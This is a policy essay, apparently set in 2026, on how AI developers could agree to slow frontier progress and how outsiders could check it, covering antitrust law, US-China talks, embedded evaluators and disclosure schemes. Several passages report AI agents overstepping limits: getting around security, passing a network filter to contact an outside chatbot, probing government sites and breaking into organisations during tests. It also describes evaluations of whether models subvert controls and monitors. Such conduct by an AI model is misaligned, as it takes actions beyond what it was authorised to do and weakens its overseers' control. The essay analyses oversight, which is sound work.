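Four people who pay for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company) and Google on 18 September. They claim that the companies made an illegal deal, largely on the day Amodei published his essay and the leaders of the other three publicly agreed with him. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs don't object to companies slowing down individually.

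The plaintiffs may struggle to prove that a deal exists, because a reply such as "Dario is right" sets no limit or date. But the Supreme Court held in 1939 that competitors can form an illegal agreement just by knowingly going along with a plan proposed to all of them. An offer to slow down if others do is therefore good evidence of an agreement, even though it is probably also the best way to reassure a nervous rival.

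The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could promise not to sue AI developers over an agreement to slow down, but states and customers could still sue, and customers who win can collect three times their losses. The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by this summer, according to *The “Safety” Cartel*.

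Congress could protect companies from all these lawsuits by passing an exemption. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already guarantees joint research projects the more lenient test, and limits damages if the partners notify the government, but it gives little protection to a plain agreement to go slower. The Defense Production Act allows the president to sponsor voluntary agreements between companies, and gives the companies that take part a defence against antitrust claims. Trump would have to find that national defence required such an agreement, which seems unlikely given what he has said.

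Companies can lawfully lobby together for a law requiring every developer to slow down, which would make an agreement between them unnecessary. Amodei prefers this route. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* quotes him as writing that regulating all US frontier companies is the most effective method, since it also covers those unwilling to cooperate. The magazine objects that only large, established companies could afford to comply. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Altman has said that OpenAI doesn't need to wait for an exemption or a new law to start giving the public more confidence in its safety. That is true of safety work, but a joint limit on speed would have to wait for one or the other.

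### China's response and the new dialogue

Chinese officials and state media attacked Amodei's essay within days. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. The Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", and China Daily wrote that a global safety framework without China "is not quite global".

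These replies were mostly objections to the restrictions on China, with much less about whether AI should slow down. The industry commentator Xiang Ligang complained that Amodei asks for China's cooperation while openly trying to widen America's lead over it (Sputnik, *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’*, 2026, citing the Global Times). The complaint has some merit, because although export controls would give American companies more time to slow down on their own, they also give China a reason to distrust an offer of a joint slowdown. Amodei could answer that China has more reason to negotiate if it can't expect to win the race, as the superpowers' nuclear talks might suggest.

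Trump and Xi Jinping nonetheless agreed at their September summit to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The two governments use different names for the dialogue. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House's announcement of a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", which uses Trump's preferred term for AI, and the Chinese government's announcement of an "AI Dialogue".

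In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said this work had begun. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, he expects the two countries to warn each other promptly about serious incidents and to share good practices for testing advanced models before release. The report mentions no limit on how fast either country develops AI.

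Even the incident channel will take work to set up. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to share. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the summit's modest results may already be close to the most that US-China relations allow. He thinks China is close enough to the lead to believe it can catch up.

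## Checking over time: embedded evaluators, auditors and signs of a real slowdown

A developer that would slow down if its rivals did needs a way to verify that they have. METR's November review could not show that, because it covered one company over a period that had already ended. A promise to slow down concerns the coming months, so someone has to keep checking.

### What continuing access adds to a review

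In a single review, the company largely decides what the reviewer reads. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it had access to a draft of an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages missing from the public version. In a 2025 review, METR used similar material along with interviews. This works well if the reviewer knows what to ask about and the company answers honestly.

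The company also knows when a review begins and ends. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer breaks a promised speed limit for six weeks of the year and leaves no record. An outsider who makes four one-week visits at random times has a 44 per cent chance of being there during at least part of the breach. If the developer sets the dates, the chance may be close to zero. An evaluator who works in the building all year can follow a decision from the first memo to the finished model.

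Evaluators can find problems when they have time inside a company. One member of METR's staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had only six days on site at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand.

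### The evaluators inside Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had started work with access like an employee's. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, the six-person team has company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

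Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds the architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share the architecture when the stakes justify it. It encourages staff to talk to the team as they would to a colleague working on alignment risks.

The six remain METR's employees, and METR publishes their findings. Anthropic can't veto what METR writes about risks, incidents or the company's practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so publicly without revealing the missing text. METR has promised that its report will describe its scope, access and limitations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. These terms are better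 than those under discussion shortly before. That same week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish.

Other evaluators get less access than METR, which is in the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is setting up. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is in that tier and is reviewing one chapter of the August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge.

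Anthropic has also chosen Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as an embedded evaluator. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no shares in a developer and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture meets that standard less clearly than METR does, because it also sells its clients services built on Claude. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership* reports that both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion in expanding this kind of work over five years.

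It is uncertain how much METR's team will be able to tell the public about the speed of progress. METR could treat rapid progress as a risk, which would bring it within the terms. But Anthropic lists computing power and training among its examples of information too sensitive to publish, and both are central to estimating its rate of progress. The team also works separately from the METR researchers who are on other Anthropic projects. If the November review counts as one of those projects, it can't use what the embedded team learns.

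No law requires Anthropic to continue the arrangement. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objected in September that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had over it, and the October terms don't change that. The embarrassment of ending the arrangement should deter Anthropic from doing so over a minor disagreement, but would deter it much less if METR were about to publish something more damaging.

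### What OpenAI agreed to

Altman promised in September that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-like access. On 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company announced agreements with four organisations, each with a different job:

- **Apollo Research** will look for signs that models try to subvert the company's controls, and test whether OpenAI would notice.
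- **METR** will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and intends to test the systems that monitor its models.
- **Transluce** will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- **Goodfire** will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, assessors can get unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring records, but each gets only what OpenAI thinks its assessment needs. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside the company for four months. Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

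But the evaluators have less access than an employee. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seem able to talk to staff and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If Apollo's team is contacted by an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved, it has to tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

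*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo as explaining that it can't publish information from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. This rule protects OpenAI against gossip and misunderstandings, but if an employee privately describes a hidden training run, Apollo has a lead that it may be unable to publish.

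Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors, but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's commitment. That seems right. The more important limit here is that all four assessments are about how models behave and whether safeguards work. None is designed to measure how fast OpenAI's models are improving, so they could all succeed without showing whether the company had sped up or slowed down.

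### What the White House Accord asks

OpenAI says its programme supports its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Anthropic describes the commitment to outside review as a pledge to "partner with independent external auditors or evaluators". The Accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

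An auditor usually checks whether a company has the controls it claims and whether they work. A developer could pass that test every year even if its models improved twice as fast as the year before. The pledge as Anthropic describes it also requires less than employee-like access, so OpenAI can plausibly say it is honouring the Accord without doing all that Altman promised. Amodei's proposed law would make embedded evaluators compulsory.

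### How far the comparison with banks holds

Clubic reports that Anthropic admits its comparison with bank supervisors is imperfect. The biggest difference is that bank examiners get their authority from American law, which lets them inspect all of a national bank's affairs and question people under oath. Their agencies can order a bank to stop a practice, fine it or remove its managers, and the bank can't make the examiners leave. METR has none of these powers, so if it found that Anthropic had broken its 14-day rule, it could publish the fact and hope that someone reacted.

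METR has one advantage over bank examiners, which is that it can publish its findings. Examiners' reports on individual banks are confidential, so the public often learns of a problem only after a bank has failed. Rivals need published findings to decide whether to match a slowdown.

There are also far fewer evaluators than bank examiners. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that six people can't audit a frontier developer because they will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. In 2012 one US agency alone had about 65 examiners inside JPMorgan Chase, yet the bank lost about $6 billion that year on trades made in London. Even ten times as many people would therefore not guarantee that METR noticed everything. Six may still be enough for a narrow question,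 such as whether a particular training run started when the company says it did.

Gyges's main worry is independence. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that under the rules for financial auditors, METR would probably have to withdraw. For example, an accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

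Banking shows that this worry is reasonable even when supervisors have legal powers. In 2009 the New York Federal Reserve asked the finance professor David Beim to find out why its supervisors had missed so much before the financial crisis. He found that they were too deferential to the banks and that staff were afraid to speak up. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings. Its supervisors had seen many of the problems but had not made the bank fix them.

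METR's November review is some evidence against capture, since it criticised how Anthropic had described its own speed. But it is little evidence of how the embedded team will behave after several years in the same office. Banking agencies rotate examiners and make senior ones wait a year before they can work for a bank they examined. OpenAI has included conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods in its protocols. Someone other than the developer could also choose the evaluators, though neither company's arrangement provides for this.

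### Which laws reach the rate of progress

Most AI laws deal with whether a developer has a plan for severe risks, follows it and reports accidents. They address the speed of progress only indirectly.

The European Union's AI Act probably comes closest. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents and information, evaluate a model itself or through experts, and request access to source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine. The Commission can use these powers only to check compliance or investigate serious risks across the EU, so it would need one of those grounds to demand a growth rate. It could make a good case if it were investigating a loss of control through self-improvement. It is less clear how far the powers extend to a model that a company uses only internally.

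The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, asks signatories, including Anthropic and OpenAI, to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution. It goes to the regulator, and the public may see only a summary.

American states rely mainly on published safety frameworks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish one and follow it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties and puts an oversight office in the department that supervises the state's banks. Illinois's SB 315 emphasises independent audits of large developers' safety practices.

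These measures don't limit the rate of AI progress. They could apply to it if a developer's framework included a threshold for it, but each developer writes its own framework. Anthropic wrote a separate document to comply with SB 53, so the doubling threshold in its voluntary policy isn't automatically a legal duty. A false statement about that threshold might still be unlawful, because SB 53 forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

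Two other Californian proposals deal with the people who do the checking. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have had the state approve private organisations to certify AI models. AB 1405, from the same year, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and let people report auditors' misconduct. Rules like these could answer part of Gyges's complaint, but they don't require anyone to measure how fast models are improving.

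Lawsuits may produce more evidence, because a court can order a company to hand over relevant documents, including ones that no embedded assessor has seen. ITPro reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, describing the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". But such a case concerns past conduct and can take years.

### What would show that a developer has slowed down

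A company that says it has slowed down may mean that it is releasing models later, has halted some training, is using less computing power, or is letting its internal models improve more slowly. Only the last is pacing, and the others don't necessarily lead to it.

If a developer finishes models on schedule but holds each one for an extra three months before release, the public sees slower progress for a while. Development inside the company continues at the same pace, and staff can use the unreleased models to build the next ones. Holding a model back can prevent customers from misusing it, but it doesn't reduce the danger the model poses inside the company.

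**Halted training.** A halt slows progress only if later models also arrive later. Researchers can use the time to test ideas on small models, then make up the delay when the large run starts. Even if all progress stopped for two weeks, it would be hard to detect afterwards. At the worked example's rate of 28.5 points a year, the stop would lower the capability index by about 1.1 points, which is too little to notice when each score has an error of 2 points.

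In the earlier example, computing power grew fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, so effective computing power grew twelvefold. If the company only doubles its computing power each year and efficiency still triples, that growth falls to sixfold and progress slows by about 28 per cent. But if AI helps the researchers raise efficiency sixfold, growth returns to twelvefold and the models improve as fast as before.

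To check whether **internal capability is growing more slowly**, an evaluator needs the score and training date of every large model, released or not. The evaluator should run some of the tests itself and give each model the same computing power per question, because a company could make its models look weaker by giving them less.

A slowdown also takes months to measure. If a developer slows from 28.5 to 20 points a year and each score has an error of 2 points, the gap between the old and new trends takes about eight months to reach twice the error in a measured rise. With half-point errors, it takes two months. Until then, evaluators have to rely on chip records, training schedules and interviews, which show whether the developer is doing what it said but not whether progress has slowed as a result.

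The slowdown also has to be deliberate. A company might run short of chips or good ideas and then claim it slowed down out of caution. An evaluator could look for a dated decision to slow down, and for usable chips that the company left idle or moved to safety work.

### The slowdowns of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both announced slowdowns this year. The table gives the reasons reported for each.

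| What slowed or stopped | Reason | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August: reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Growing risks from developing and testing more capable models | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, August: its largest planned training run | The same | On hold until 28 August |
| OpenAI, September: training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | Agents had got around its security | No end date announced at the time |
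| OpenAI, September: the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | October release shelved |
| Anthropic, August: higher-risk training environments and outside cyber tests | Improving alignment and security | Several weeks |

In an August post quoted by PYMNTS, OpenAI said it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling" because the risks of working with models grow as they become more capable. This reason is based on how capable its models had become. OpenAI used the two weeks to harden its research environments and extend its monitoring. Astra came out on 3 September and scored close to the public trend, so the pause had no visible effect on it. Much of Astra's training had probably happened before the pause, and a delay would be more likely to show in the models that followed.

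The September pause was broader. The Press Trust of India traced it to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards. If the pause had stopped all progress, the index would have fallen about half a point further behind its trend each week at the example's rate, so the pause would have had to last for months to show up clearly.

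Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. This delayed a release, but the delay alone doesn't show whether OpenAI kept using the model or what it learned from it.

Anthropic described its halt in a post at the end of August, a month after disclosing that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. It paused only some of its training environments, so other training could continue. METR's estimate of faster progress covers the year to October, which includes the weeks of the halt, but such a short, partial halt would hardly affect a yearly average.

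No outside body appears to have publicly confirmed how long any of these pauses lasted or whether they slowed the growth of capability. The companies may well have done exactly what they said, and they had practical reasons to stop, since agents were escaping from their test systems. But the public evidence supports only halted training and a delayed release, and nobody has shown that the pauses amounted to pacing.

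Neither company attributed any of them to progress that was faster than forecast. They cited the growing risks of capable models, misbehaving agents and weak security.

Anthropic's November measures, the delay to pretraining and the 14-day wait, will be easier to check, because METR's embedded team could confirm both from chip records and access logs. To show that the measures slowed Anthropic down, the team would also have to compare the models that finish training later in 2027 with what the company expected before the delay.

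### A minimum disclosure

A developer could let others check its claims about how fast it is progressing by publishing four things on a fixed schedule, none of which would reveal how it trains its models.

1. **Dated forecasts.** Before testing a new model, the developer gives its evaluator a sealed forecast of the model's index score, with a range. A company that plans to slow down also forecasts what would have happened otherwise. The evaluator keeps every forecast and publishes them all with the results.
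2. **Delayed scores.** Three months after a large model finishes training, the developer publishes its score and the date training ended, whether or not it has released the model. Failed and abandoned runs go on the list too.
3. **Growth of computing power.** Once a year the developer publishes how many times more computing power it used than the year before, with separate figures for training and experiments. It need not give the total.
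4. **A signed range.** The evaluator publishes its own range for the acceleration factor, the baseline period and the probability that the true figure lies inside the range. It also states whether evidence it can't publish would change the range much.

Suppose that in January a company announces that it will slow its progress from 28.5 to 20 points a year. It makes a sealed forecast that its best internal score will rise by 14 points by July without the slowdown and by 10 with it. In October it reports that the actual rise was 10.5 points. Its computing power has doubled over the year instead of quadrupling, and the evaluator estimates growth at 17 to 25 points a year, with 80 per cent confidence. An outsider could reasonably conclude that the company had slowed down, though perhaps by less than it promised, but would know nothing about its training methods.

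The company could still cheat in several ways. It might forecast unrealistically fast progress so that ordinary progress looked like restraint, though this would become clear from its record after a few models. It might also leave a training run off the list. To catch this, the evaluator would add up the chip hours of all the listed runs and ask the company to explain any large difference from the company's total.

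A three-month delay in publishing scores is a compromise. At 28.5 points a year, a developer gains about seven points in that time, nearly half the distance to the dangerous level in the example, but a shorter delay would give rivals more information about unreleased models. The evaluator should therefore see each score immediately and be free to warn a regulator or the public if the company passes a threshold before the scores are due to be published.

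Even a bare score could make a race worse, because a rival that learns it is behind might speed up. But rivals already guess at each other's progress, and one that overestimates a competitor's lead has just as much reason to hurry. Competition law is a more practical constraint, because companies that announce future plans to one another are more likely to seem to be coordinating than companies that publish past results. Sealing the forecasts until the results are in would reduce that risk, and a developer could start with its next model without asking anyone else to join.
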